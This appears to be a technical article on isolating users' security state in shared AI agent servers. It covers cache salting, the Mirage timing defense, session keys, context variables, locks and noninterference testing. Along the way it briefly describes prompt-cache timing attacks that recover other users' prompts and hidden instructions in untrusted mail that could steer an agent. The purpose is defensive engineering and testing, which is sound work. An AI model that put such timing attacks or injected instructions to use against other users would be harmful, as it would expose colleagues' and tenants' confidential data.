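Using one salt per tenant takes less computation than using one per user because colleagues can still share the processed instructions. It hides the company's prompts from the competitor, but it doesn't hide Alice's prompts from her colleague Bob. Gu et al. consider sharing within an organisation a slight risk because the organisation decides who its members are. The risk is larger if the assistant handles matters that some colleagues must not know about, such as planned dismissals.

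Addagada proposes adding the salt only where the private part of a prompt begins. For 2,000 shared tokens followed by 119 private ones, this would keep 93% of the time full sharing saves. With 1,500 shared tokens, it would keep about 63%. Both figures are estimates calculated from the measured times. Current servers don't offer the setting this method needs, and any instructions specific to one customer would have to come after the salt.

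Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, leaves the cache shared but disguises the timing. It counts how many different continuations users have tried after the sensitive beginning of a prompt. Once there are too many, it delays replies so that cached prompts look like new ones. The processor can work on other requests during the delay. In their tests, attacks succeeded barely more often than random guessing, and the server handled up to 1.6 times as many requests as it did with separate caches.

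Mirage doesn't delay the first few attempts, because an attacker needs many to reconstruct a long unknown text. That is a weakness if one attempt is enough, as it is for Addagada's forms with a single unknown field. A salt blocks even the first attempt. This gives a clinic or law firm a good reason to accept the slower cache, because even the fact that somebody asked about a certain person is confidential there.

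## Which designs keep each user's security state apart?

The company assistant failed because it stored Alice's identity and label in fields of an object that Bob also used. A developer can store that state in four other places.

| Design | Where Alice's state is | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanging shared agent | Her session record | Loading and saving the record for each request | An add-on keeps her data in a field |
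| New agent for each request | An object that only her request uses | Building the object and closing it properly | The new object points to an old, shared one |
| Task-local variables | A context attached to her asynchronous task | Dependencies that are hard to see in the code | Two contexts refer to the same changeable object |
| Separate process or virtual machine | Memory that other users' processes can't reach | Memory and start-up time | A router or an outside store mixes up users |

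### An unchanging agent with a session record

The corrected assistant looks much like the faulty one:

```
class Assistant:                        # still one object for the whole company
    async def run(self, user, session):
        while True:
            step = await model(session.messages)
            if step.is_answer: return step.text
            if step.tool == "send_message" and session.tainted: return "Blocked"
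            session.messages += await call_tool(step, user)
            if step.tool == "read_mail": session.tainted = True
```

`user` is now an argument, so each run has its own. `session` holds the label together with the messages the label describes. If Bob's run starts while Alice's is waiting, his run has different values for `user` and `session` than hers.

Tools need the user's identity too, and the model must not be able to choose it. Microsoft's *Python 2026 Significant Changes Guide* shows how to do this for a tool that sends email. The application passes the user's identifier to the run, and the framework gives it to the tool in a context object. The model sees only the tool's other arguments, so a hidden instruction can't make it fill in another user's identifier.

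Passing the right identifier has no effect if the tool ignores it. Agno's *Using Providers* describes shared components that forward each caller's user and session identifiers to a sub-agent, but use the same credentials, folders and database engines for every caller. Agno warns that two callers with different identifiers may still reach the same data. For example, Bob's request would reach the database with his own identifier, but the database might run it with the rights of a service account that can read Alice's files.

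This design adds little overhead beyond loading and saving the session, but the session can hold only data that the server can save. Microsoft's hosting package reports an error if a developer puts an unsupported live object, such as an open connection, in a session. The developer then has to keep the connection somewhere else, and a field on the shared agent is the obvious place. That is fine if the connection carries no user's identity, but otherwise it can put a user's login back on the shared object.

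### Is one agent instance safe for many sessions?

A shared agent instance keeps each user's security state separate if no component attached to it stores data that one user's run can change and another's can read. A developer usually can't tell from the code that creates the agent whether this condition holds.

Many HTTP clients, for example, store the cookies they receive and send them back later. `AGUIChatClient`, which lets a program call an agent on another server, used to do this by default. If Alice's run logged in through a shared client, Bob's next request could have carried her cookie. Microsoft has since turned off cookie storage in the clients that the framework creates. Developers who need cookies must supply their own client, and Microsoft tells them to use it for only one authenticated principal.

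Python also has less visible places for shared data. All objects of a class share a list defined in the class body, unless the code replaces it. A function that caches results by its arguments will return Alice's result to Bob if the user isn't one of the arguments.

Microsoft's developers have had to separate this kind of state. The release notes on Releasebot include a change that creates a separate manager for each Magentic workflow, in which one agent coordinates others (#8581). Two .NET changes isolate the response cache of Foundry's toolbox (#8848) and the place where the GitHub Copilot integration prepares attachments (#8846). The one-line entries mention no leak between users, but all three changes concern framework code that an application developer would have had little reason to inspect.

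The common advice to share one instance is therefore sound if the agent has no add-ons or if somebody has checked them. For any other agent, creating a new instance for each request is the safer default. Microsoft recommends this whenever an agent keeps changeable state outside its `AgentSession`.

### A new agent for each request

Version 1.20.0 of the Python framework, released on 2 October 2026, rebuilt Foundry hosting around this idea (#8372). A developer can give the server either a finished agent or a factory, a function that creates one. The two look almost identical:

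```
ResponsesHostServer(agent=create_agent)      # calls the function for every request
ResponsesHostServer(agent=create_agent())    # creates one agent for everybody
```

Both lines are valid, and they usually behave the same with one user at a time. A reviewer could easily miss the extra pair of brackets.

A factory would make `self.user` safe in the faulty assistant, because Bob's overlapping request would have a different `self`. `self.tainted` would still be wrong, as it was when every run reset it. Microsoft notes that a factory doesn't preserve an object's fields, so anything a later request needs has to be in the session or another supported store. Labels and pending approvals therefore still need a session record.

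The overhead depends on what the factory builds. It can reuse a resource-intensive connection that carries no user's identity and create only the small objects around it. The hosting package opens and closes the agent for every request, even if the request fails or the user cancels it, but it doesn't manage every add-on and credential. Microsoft tells developers to close only what the factory created. Closing a shared connection at the end of Alice's request could make Bob's request fail halfway through.

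This design fails when new objects contain old ones, as GitHub's controllers did in 2021. Microsoft's documentation on workflow state shows how easily this happens. Workflows consist of executors, the components that carry out the steps. In one example, a developer creates two executors and then builds two workflows from them:

```
a, b = ExecutorA(), ExecutorB()
builder = WorkflowBuilder(start_executor=a).add_edge(a, b)
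for_alice = builder.build()
for_bob   = builder.build()      # a new workflow with the same two executors
```

`for_alice` and `for_bob` are different objects, but they share every field on `a`. Microsoft recommends moving all of these lines into a function and calling it once for each workflow. The workflows still share state if their executors refer to the same mutable object outside the function.

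Some executors take too many resources to build for every run. Microsoft's *Resettable Executors* describes an interface for clearing an executor between runs. If a shared executor doesn't implement the interface, the framework marks the workflow as non-reusable, and later runs raise an error. This check catches a missing reset method but not one that leaves a field uncleared, which was FrankenPHP's problem. Resetting also requires each run to finish before the next begins. Microsoft recommends new instances by default because they separate runs most strongly.

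### Variables that belong to a task

Passing `user` through every function is tedious, and a library in the middle may not accept it as a parameter. Python's context variables solve this by giving each asynchronous task its own value under the same name.

```
current_user = ContextVar("current_user")       # no default value

async def handle(request):
    current_user.set(request.verified_user)
    return await agent.run(request.text)

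def open_file(name):
    return files.open(name, as_user=current_user.get())
```

A task is a piece of asynchronous work that Python can pause and resume, and servers commonly create one for each request. Each task has a context, which records the current value of every context variable. When Python switches from Alice's task to Bob's, it also switches contexts, so `open_file` finds the right user. Thread-local storage would mix up the two users because both tasks run on the same thread.

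Whether a function sees Alice's value depends on how the program starts it.

| How the program starts a function | Value at the start | Does the caller see a new value set inside? |
|---|---|---|
| `await f()` | The caller's | Yes |
| `asyncio.create_task(f())` | A copy from when the task was created | No |
| `asyncio.to_thread(f)` | A copy from when the call was made | No |
| `loop.run_in_executor(None, f)` | Whatever the pool's worker thread has, often nothing | No |
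| `threading.Thread(target=f).start()` | Nothing, in standard builds of Python | No |

The last two rows can break tools that do slow work in a thread. If `open_file` runs in a worker thread where `current_user` has no value, `current_user.get()` raises an error and no file opens. This is the right result, so the variable should have no default. A developer who added the service account as a default to stop the error would let every such call use that account's rights.

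A worker thread can also hold the wrong value, because thread pools reuse their threads. If Alice's job sets `current_user` and doesn't restore it, Bob's next job on that thread can read her name. Since version 3.14, the free-threaded builds of Python, which can run Python code on several threads at once, have by default started each new thread with a copy of its creator's context. A pool thread that starts during Alice's request can keep her values for later jobs. Copying the context explicitly for each job avoids both problems.

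#### Why a changeable object defeats the separation

Copying a context copies references to objects, not the objects themselves. This variable looks task-local but isn't:

```
state = ContextVar("state", default={"tainted": False})

state.get()["tainted"] = True       # changes the one dictionary everybody shares
state.set({"tainted": True})        # changes only the current context
```

If no request has called `set`, Alice's and Bob's contexts both return the same default dictionary, so a change by either user affects both. The same problem occurs if the server creates one dictionary at startup and puts it into each request's context.

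Always using `set` creates a different problem, because a value set in one task doesn't reach the task that started it. Suppose the model calls two tools at once, and the assistant starts a task for each. One task reads a stranger's mail and calls `state.set({"tainted": True})`. The main task's label stays clean, so it permits the next message even though the mail is now in the conversation.

The server therefore needs to keep Alice's label in an object that all the tasks in her run share with each other but not with Bob's run. It can do this by loading her session, putting the session object into the context variable, and only then starting other tasks. Those tasks all change the same label, and the server can save it at the end.

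Context variables suit the caller's identity and credential, which should last for one run. They don't carry state into later runs, but a background task can hold them too long. If Alice's request starts a task that keeps a tool connection open, the task keeps a copy of her context until the connection closes, even while serving Bob. Version 1.23.0 of the Python framework isolates the task contexts of MCP connections (#9451), which may fix this, but the Releasebot entry doesn't describe the fault.

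### A separate process or machine

An operating system gives every process its own memory. If Alice and Bob have separate processes, a badly placed field, a global variable or an environment variable affects only one of them. The sample GitHub agent that stored users' tokens in environment variables would not have shared them between users if each user had a separate process. A virtual machine also has its own operating system and files, which matters if the agent saves documents or runs programs a model wrote.

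Microsoft (2026) says that every session in Foundry gets a sandbox in its own virtual machine. The machine shuts down when the session is idle, and the customer stops paying for it. The next request restarts it with the same files and session identity.

Separation at this level takes a lot of memory when many sessions are active at once. If each agent process needs 200 megabytes, a thousand active users would need 200 gigabytes, whereas a thousand session records of 100 kilobytes each would take only 100 megabytes. Running one process for each tenant can save money and keeps competitors apart, but Alice and Bob work for the same company, so they would share a process again.

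Processes with separate memory can still mix up data through outside resources they share, such as a service account or a Redis record. In Check Point's attack on ChatGPT, an internal package service connected two accounts in this way. The platform also has to send each request to the right machine. Microsoft's hosting package checks this for its Responses interface by comparing any sandbox identifier in the request with the one the platform configured, and refuses the request if they differ.

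Foundry can combine three of the four designs. Each session runs in its own virtual machine, a factory creates an agent for each request, and the stores for saved state use keys that identify the user. A mistake in one layer then doesn't necessarily expose another user's data.

### Asbestos and its event processes

Operating-system researchers had already looked for a design between one process for all users and one process per user. *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System* (Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, 2005) described a prototype in which a single process could serve many users without leaking one user's data to another.

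Asbestos used information-flow labels enforced by its kernel, the core of the operating system. A process that had read Alice's data could send messages only to recipients allowed to receive her data. An ordinary web server would soon have read both Alice's and Bob's data, so it would carry both users' restrictions and could not safely reply to either. Sharing one context label across the whole company assistant causes the same problem.

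Event processes divided such a server into isolated contexts. When a message from a new user arrived, the kernel could create an event process that began with the server's existing memory. All event processes shared the pages, or fixed-size blocks of memory, that none of them had changed. If Alice's event process wrote to a page, the kernel gave it a private copy, which stayed available for her later requests. Each event process also had its own label, so reading Alice's data restricted only the part of the server that worked for her.

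Under this arrangement, even a field such as `self.tainted` could have been safe. Alice's event process would have changed the field on its private copy of the memory page, and Bob's would still have had the original value. Because the separation didn't depend on the program's own code, a programmer who forgot that the object was shared would not have caused a leak. A normal Python process lacks this protection, since any function that can find an object can change it.

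A web server that isolated users in this way needed about 1.5 pages of memory per user. With the usual 4-kilobyte pages on PCs, that is 6 kilobytes, or 60 megabytes for 10,000 users. The separation itself therefore took little memory, but an agent server today could need more, because a single conversation can easily exceed 6 kilobytes under any design. The larger obstacle is that developers would have to run their software on an operating system with this feature, and the common ones don't have it. Agent frameworks have instead rebuilt parts of the idea in ordinary code, with session records and ownership checks.

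### Building an isolation key

Session records protect Alice only if the server finds the right one. Suppose her browser asks for session 7. The number identifies the conversation but doesn't prove that it's hers, because Bob could send the same number. Even a long random number can be copied.

The server should therefore combine the number with facts from a login that it has verified:

```
def session_key(login, session_id):
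    parts = [login.tenant, login.user, session_id]
    if any(not part for part in parts): refuse()
    return sha256(json_encode(parts))
```

| Verified login | Session number in the request | What the server looks up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice at Acme | 7 | (Acme, Alice, 7) | Alice's conversation |
| Bob at Acme | 7 | (Acme, Bob, 7) | No record |
| Bob at Acme, with `user=Alice` in the request body | 7 | (Acme, Bob, 7) | No record |
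| Another Alice, at a competitor | 7 | (Competitor, Alice, 7) | No record |

The encoding keeps the parts separate, whereas joining them with a colon would not. The hash gives every key the same length and keeps names out of the key. The protection comes from taking the tenant and user from the login. The hash doesn't prove ownership, because anyone who knew the three values could compute it. If the company accepts logins from several identity services, the key should also include the service, since two services may both have a user called `42`.

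Microsoft's hosting package similarly builds its storage key from the user and sandbox identifiers that the platform supplies. The conversation and response identifiers that a caller sends only select an item within that user's part of the store. Custom stores don't get this protection automatically, and Microsoft tells their developers to implement it.

If a team wants to share a conversation, the key can contain the team instead of the user, but the server must still identify which member is making each request. Otherwise, Bob could answer an approval prompt meant for Alice, because both are allowed to read the conversation.

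#### When the identity is missing

A missing value is dangerous if the server replaces it with the same value for every session. When a session has no identifier or history key, Microsoft's sample code for a database history provider falls back to the word `default`, as the old Redis history key did. This fallback is fine for a demonstration but unsafe on a shared server.

The AG-UI package used to leave developers entirely responsible for keeping users' security state apart. Its earlier notes on PyPI, the public Python package index, included a warning that the endpoint through which users reach the agent did not enforce authentication by default. Since change #9413, developers have had to choose between a scope function and a single-user declaration.

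Microsoft made the function fail closed, so if it returns nothing or an empty string, the request ends with an error before the server opens any saved state and never falls back to single-user operation. The package also uses the scope exactly as the function returns it, so two names that differ only in spaces or capital letters don't merge as they could in the old Redis memory.

The rule cannot detect a false declaration. A developer might require everybody to log in and also set `single_user=True`, perhaps because the login check seems sufficient. Alice and Bob would then log in separately, but the server would treat them as the same person when it looked up their state. Microsoft warns against this combination and against an old compatibility option that looks up add-ons' saved state by thread identifier alone. That option is unsafe on a shared service even if the scope function is correct.

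### How Agent Framework rejects shared workflows

Some objects already contain one user's state when a second user reaches them. Change #10035 handles this case by reserving a workflow's `AgentSession` for the first authorization scope that uses it. If Alice runs a shared workflow first, Bob gets a `WORKFLOW_SCOPE_CONFLICT` error.

Bob can't use the service in that case, but the fault is now obvious. The fix is a factory that creates a new workflow, with new executors and sessions, for every call. Microsoft's framework rejects factories that return an object belonging to another scope, which catches code that builds new workflows around old executors.

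The factory makes it easier to fall into the check's known gap, sessions loaded from shared storage, because it receives only a thread identifier and not the scope. A developer who wants conversations to survive a restart might write:

```
def build_workflow(thread_id):
    session = AgentSession.from_dict(saved[thread_id])     # no owner in the key
    return new_workflow(session)
```

If Bob sends Alice's thread ID, the package calls the factory separately for his scope. The factory loads her session into a new object, and the ownership check passes because no other scope has used that object. Bob's workflow then has Alice's history and her "always approve" rules.

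Microsoft states this limit and tells developers to start every session in a factory with fresh state. To continue a conversation, developers can use the package's checkpoint storage, which restores a saved workflow only for the scope and thread that saved it. The check also doesn't cover custom executors of other types, or two sessions that refer to the same provider conversation or share a state dictionary.

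The package also rejects any agent that uses a whole workflow as a tool, because everyone who called that agent would reach the same workflow. It can't detect this when an add-on supplies the tool during a run or when a developer's own function calls a workflow, so those cases need the same inspection as any other add-on.

### Two requests in one session

Correct keys don't stop Alice's own requests from overwriting each other. Suppose the model provider stores her history and the server stores her label. Her laptop and phone both send a request, and each run loads a clean label. The laptop's run reads a stranger's mail and saves the label as untrusted. The phone's run then finishes and overwrites that label with its older, clean copy, so her history contains the mail but her label is clean.

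A lock for each session makes the second request wait. The lock should use the full isolation key, because a lock on the number 7 alone would make Bob wait for Alice. The server also shouldn't hold the lock while a run waits overnight for an approval. It can save the paused run and release the lock.

Locks take up memory. According to Releasebot, the hosting code kept every session's lock after the session's runs had finished, until Microsoft changed this in version 1.21.0 (#9172). Deleting a lock too early would be worse than keeping it, because a waiting request might hold the old lock while a new request created another, and both would run at once.

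With several processes, the stores also need conditional writes like those in OpenClaw's approval design. Each saved record has a version, and a save succeeds only if the version hasn't changed since the run loaded the record. In the example, the phone's save would fail. Microsoft's default hosted stores work this way, but Microsoft points out that a conflict may appear only after a tool has acted. By the time the phone's save fails, its run may already have sent a message that the correct label would have blocked.

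The Responses host avoids some of these late conflicts. If the provider or the agent itself supplies the history of a named conversation, the host claims the conversation with a conditional write before it calls the agent. A second request then fails before it reaches the provider. If the first run crashes, its claim remains, because the provider may already have changed the conversation. Alice then has to start a new conversation, because retrying could repeat actions or continue from an unknown state.

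AG-UI is less strict by default. Microsoft supports only one active run per scope and thread but normally doesn't enforce this, so the last snapshot saved replaces any earlier one. If a developer lets runs continue after the browser disconnects, the endpoint refuses a second request that would change the same thread, but it can't detect requests that reach another process.

### When a session expires

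Foundry's default stores keep a new session for 30 days after the last write. If Alice keeps using a conversation, it never expires, and neither does an "always allow" approval in its session record. A standing approval therefore needs its own expiry date.

The label and the history have to expire together. If the label expired first, the server could start with a clean label while the model still read last month's mail in the history. AG-UI's snapshots avoid this problem on deletion, because deleting a snapshot removes the messages and the private state together.

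By contrast, if the package can't read the private part of a snapshot when restoring it, it logs the error and continues without that part, so that an outdated format can't block a conversation forever. This is sensible for a memory add-on's working notes, but losing a label this way would leave untrusted messages in the conversation with nothing marking them as untrusted. The history checks added to FIDES in version 1.26.0 should catch this, but a developer who stores labels in a custom add-on would have to refuse the run explicitly.

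The hosting package never reads state that Foundry saved before the new keys existed, so users can't resume the sessions, workflows or approvals in it. Microsoft warns that looking up this state by user alone would be unsafe, and that any migration must verify both the original user and the original sandbox.

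## How can a developer test that nothing crosses between sessions?

The property to test is called noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it for systems in which several users enter commands and see outputs. Alice does not interfere with Bob if he sees the same outputs whether or not she does anything. If `w` is a sequence of commands from both users, and `purge(w)` is the same sequence without Alice's commands, then

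```
what Bob sees after w  =  what Bob sees after purge(w)      for every w
```

The company assistant with one context label for everybody fails this test:

| Sequence | Bob's result with a shared label | Bob's result with separate labels |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reads outside mail, then Bob sends a message | Blocked | Sent |
| Bob sends a message | Sent | Sent |

With the shared label, Bob's result depends on Alice, even though none of her data reached him. A developer could not tell this from the first run alone, because blocking a message is sometimes correct.

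Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference* note that the definition assumes the system contains no sensitive information at the start. A test can easily violate this assumption. If a shared memory already holds Alice's facts from yesterday, Bob may receive them in both runs, and the results will match despite the leak. Both runs should therefore start with empty stores, and Alice's data should enter through her own requests.

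According to the slides, the definition may also be difficult to apply to real systems. Taken literally, it forbids Alice from editing a document she shares with Bob, or from slowing down his replies by using the server. A developer has to list the intended sharing and decide which of Bob's outputs to compare. Answers, tool calls, refusals and saved state are a reasonable choice, but a test that ignores response times won't detect a leak through a prompt cache.

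In *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2014), Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues automated such comparisons for small simulated computers that label data as secret or public. Their software generated random pairs of programs that differed only in secret values, ran each pair, and checked for differences in the public results. It quickly found short failing examples for more than 45 bugs. Checking a condition at each step could work much better than comparing only the final results. A developer testing an agent can likewise compare Bob's saved state after every step of Alice's run. If her mail changes his label, the test fails at once, even if Bob never requests a tool that the label would block.

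### Scripted replies instead of a model

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so two runs may differ even when nothing leaks. The test should replace the model with a function that returns prepared replies, such as a call to `read_mail` followed by a call to `send_message`. The function can also record the text it receives. Bob's prompts should be identical in both runs, apart from timestamps and random identifiers.

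If the replacement keeps one queue of replies for all users, Bob may get a reply meant for Alice, and the test will report a leak that the real server doesn't have. The replacement should choose each reply by session. It should also wait before replying, because Python's `await` lets another task run only if the operation pauses. With instant replies, Alice's run might finish before Bob's starts, and the race would not occur.

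Scripted replies don't test the real model client or the provider's stored conversations and caches. They also can't show what a real model would do with another user's text or a leaked reference. A few tests therefore have to use the real service.

### Why ordinary tests and load tests miss the fault

A typical test creates an agent, sends it a request from one user, checks the answer and discards the agent, so no second user ever reaches the same object. Sending a second user's request after the first user's run has finished would catch a label that nothing resets. It would miss a label that the second user's run resets while the first user's run is still waiting.

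Even a large number of passing tests is weak evidence of isolation if the tests leave out the identities. When eavanvalkenburg proposed approval changes to Microsoft's hosting package, an automated report listed 8,005 tests and no failures. But reviewers found that the tests never supplied an isolation key when calling one function with isolation checks. If neither the request nor the stored approval has a key, the two match, so the test can pass even if the comparison doesn't work.

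The obvious next step is to send many requests at once and wait for a failure. Suppose that a fraction `p` of paired requests fails, independently of each other. The chance of seeing at least one failure in `n` pairs, and the number of pairs needed for a 95% chance, are

```
P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)
```

| Pairs that fail | Pairs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
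|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 |

If a fault appears in one of every 10,000 pairs of overlapping sessions, a test of 1,000 pairs would miss it about nine times out of ten. Running 30,000 pairs one after another would take 83 hours with a real model at ten seconds per pair, or ten minutes with scripted replies at 20 milliseconds per pair. Even 30,000 pairs without a failure are only evidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000, so a service with a million overlapping pairs a day could still have close to 100 failures in that time.

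The calculation is also optimistic. Repeating one script on one machine tends to produce similar timings, so 30,000 pairs may amount to far fewer independent trials. In *Parallel astream() on the same compiled graph leaks messages between streams*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a user posted a script to show text from one request appearing in another's output and warned that it might take several runs to trigger the fault.

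### Forcing the overlap

A better test controls the timing. Suppose the company assistant now asks a policy service before each tool call but still keeps the user's identity in a field:

```
allowed = await policy.allows(self.user, step)      # may switch here
if allowed: await call_tool(step, self.user)
```

The test replaces the policy service with one that makes the normal decision but delays Alice's answer, so her run pauses between the check and the action.

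```
class PausingPolicy:
    def __init__(self):
        self.checked, self.resume = Event(), Event()

    async def allows(self, user, step):
        answer = rules.allow(user, step)       # the normal decision
        if user == "Alice":
            self.checked.set()                 # her check is done
            await self.resume.wait()           # hold her run here
        return answer

async def test_alice_sends_as_alice():
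    policy, tools = PausingPolicy(), RecordingTools()
    agent = Assistant(ScriptedModel(), policy, tools)    # one object, as on the server
    alice = create_task(agent.run("Alice", ["Send my report"]))
    await policy.checked.wait()
    await agent.run("Bob", ["Book a room"])              # Bob's whole run
    policy.resume.set()
    await alice
    assert tools.sender_of("my report") == "Alice"
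```

Bob's run changes `self.user` to Bob, so Alice's report goes out under his name and the assertion fails every time. One run of this test can replace thousands of runs with random pairs. If the assistant passes `user` as an argument instead of storing it in `self.user`, the assertion holds.

Each wait needs a time limit. Without one, a server that locks the whole agent during Alice's run would make the test hang, because Bob's run could never finish.

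To test the label, the developer moves the pause to the scripted model. After Alice's run has read the mail, the model holds its reply until Bob's run has started and finished, then requests `send_message` for Alice. The request should be refused.

This method tests only the overlaps the developer chooses. If each run has three waits, the waits divide it into four uninterrupted pieces, and two runs can interleave in 70 ways. With ten waits each, they can interleave in 705,432 ways. A test suite can try all 70, but for longer runs it is more practical to insert Bob's whole run at each of Alice's waits, which takes ten tests when she has ten waits. Those tests would miss a fault that occurs only when the two runs alternate several times, or one that needs a third request, as GitHub's 2021 leak did.

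### What the test should assert

| Security state | Action to test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Context label | Alice's run reads untrusted mail, and both users then try to send a message | The server blocks Alice's message and sends Bob's |
| Variable store | Bob's session uses Alice's reference in a tool call and in a call to the quarantined model | The server refuses both, and the error contains none of her text |
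| Pending approval | Bob answers "yes" with Alice's request identifier | Nothing runs, and her request is still pending |
| Standing approval | Alice chooses "always allow", and Bob requests the same tool | The server asks Bob |
| Credential | Alice and Bob use the same tool in turn, then at the same time | Each call reaches the tool with its own user's credential |

Every test of a refusal also needs a matching action that should succeed, because otherwise a server that rejected all approvals would pass. For example, after refusing Bob's answer, the server should accept Alice's and run her call exactly once, with the arguments she saw.

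The test should read the saved state directly instead of relying on the agent's answers. In *Session state contamination happening in concurrent agno agent instants*, arun477 reported that two simultaneous sessions had separate chat histories in the database but the same session state. Checking only the chat histories would have missed this. When the agents ran in separate processes, arun477 saw no contamination, so a test runner that gives each user a separate process could hide the same kind of fault.

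### Planted strings

A developer can put a long random value, called a planted string, in one user's data and then search for it everywhere else. A model could make up file names that happen to match another user's, but it has practically no chance of making up a particular 128-bit random value. If Alice's string appears in Bob's session, it came from her data.

tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), a blog post about tools that share hidden storage, recommends planting strings in one tenant's documents, memories and tool arguments. The tester then uses the agent as another tenant and searches its answers, caches, traces and retrieved passages. Using a different string for each store identifies where a leak began.

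The other user must make requests that could cause the string to appear. A search index is unlikely to return Alice's invoice if Bob asks only about holidays, so he should ask about invoices too. Some test users should also have similar identifiers, such as `Li-Na` and `li.na`, which the old Redis memory could have treated as the same person.

LatticeFlow AI's *Session Isolation (Claude Managed Agent)* describes a commercial test that uses a real agent. To check memory, the tester tells the agent a secret in one session and asks for it in the next. A second model judges whether the answer shows any knowledge of the secret. To check files, the test has the agent write a string to a known path and confirms that the write succeeded. A new session then tries to read the file, and the test searches every tool result for the string. In one LatticeFlow AI sample report, the memory check passes but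 the file check fails because both sessions use the same file system.

The file check gives stronger evidence than the memory check because a tool result shows what the tool returned, while an agent may deny having a secret that is in its prompt. Neither check would detect most race conditions, because the two sessions run one after the other.

String searches can also miss a real leak. A summary may drop the string, or Bob's answer may depend on Alice's document without quoting it. tianpan.co therefore recommends recording the identifier of every retrieved document and checking that each belongs to the tenant who made the request. A lost label or a misplaced approval contains no string to find, so developers still need the assertions in the table to detect those failures.

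### After a cancellation or a restart

The connection fault behind ChatGPT's 2023 leak appeared only after a cancelled request. Debian's copy of redis-py, the library that had the fault, includes a regression test that recreates this situation. The test puts a small proxy in front of Redis to delay its replies. It waits until the proxy has sent a command, pauses another hundredth of a second, and cancels the request. It then requests `bar` and checks that it receives the value of `bar`, not the leftover reply to the cancelled request.

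The test then sends two more commands, which helps because one leftover reply can shift every later reply. Wiz's *CVE-2023-28859* notes that the fault affected both single commands and pipelines (batches of commands). The redis-py tests cover pipelines separately.

A developer can cancel Alice's run at each point where it waits, such as during a model call, a tool call or a save, then immediately send Bob's request through the same server. Interrupted runs can also leave unfinished state in memory. According to Releasebot, version 1.22.0 of Microsoft's Python framework began discarding pending workflow state after a failed or interrupted execution (#8819).

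Another test should start Bob's task from code that is handling Alice's request. Python copies the context variables from Alice's request into the new task, so a tool call made before the server sets Bob's identity could use her credential. The server should refuse that call.

A restart test stops the process while Alice's session contains untrusted mail, a stored variable and a pending approval. It then starts a new process, because creating a new agent in the old one would keep global variables and cached connections. Bob sends the first request, and then Alice continues her session. Her session should still be labeled untrusted, and Bob should be unable to use her variable or answer her approval request. If the design cancels approvals on restart, a "yes" from Alice to the old request should have no effect.

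Saved data from an older version needs a test too. The tests in eavanvalkenburg's proposal cover approvals saved before isolation keys existed and workflow checkpoints with no recorded owner. A test that creates all its data with the new code would never load such records.

### Logs that can prove a leak

Tests can't cover every way sessions can overlap, so the server should also log enough to investigate a suspected leak. The entry for each read, write or tool call should include the identity behind the request and the owner of the data it used.

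| Field | Source of the value |
|---|---|
| Requesting tenant, principal, session and run | The verified login and the server's record of the run |
| Stored item and its tenant, principal and session | The item itself |
| Owner of the credential | The credential that the tool call used |
| Label and policy decision | The check, including checks that permitted the call |
| Approval and the person who answered | The approval record |
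| Process and agent instance | The server |

The requester and the owner must come from different places. If the company assistant took both from `self.user`, they would match even when it opened Alice's file for Bob. With separate sources, an engineer can search for mismatches:

```
SELECT * FROM access_log
WHERE request_tenant  <> owner_tenant
   OR request_user    <> owner_user
   OR request_session <> owner_session
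```

This query works for state that belongs to one session. For shared documents and long-term memories, the developer needs to compare each access with the permissions in force at the time.

tianpan.co recommends logging the tenant filter that each store applied and checking it during load tests. That would catch a missing filter, but not the Redis memory fault, because the application did pass the correct identifier there. The log therefore also needs the owner of each item that the store returned.

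Logging writes matters as much as logging reads. After a mix-up like Agno's, a later read looks legitimate because Bob owns the record. Only the log entry for the original write connects Alice's run to Bob's session, so the server has to keep its log entries long enough to investigate a delayed complaint.

A framework may not fill in these fields automatically. Since version 1.28.0, Microsoft's .NET framework has let the application supply a conversation identifier for workflow traces, but it doesn't derive one from the session identifier (#9899).

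The log is also a shared store, so it should hold identifiers and digests instead of prompts and files. Such a log would have helped with the Claude Code report about the Minecraft temple. It keeps no customer text, so even under zero data retention, an engineer could have used it to check which stored items went into the prompt and who owned them.
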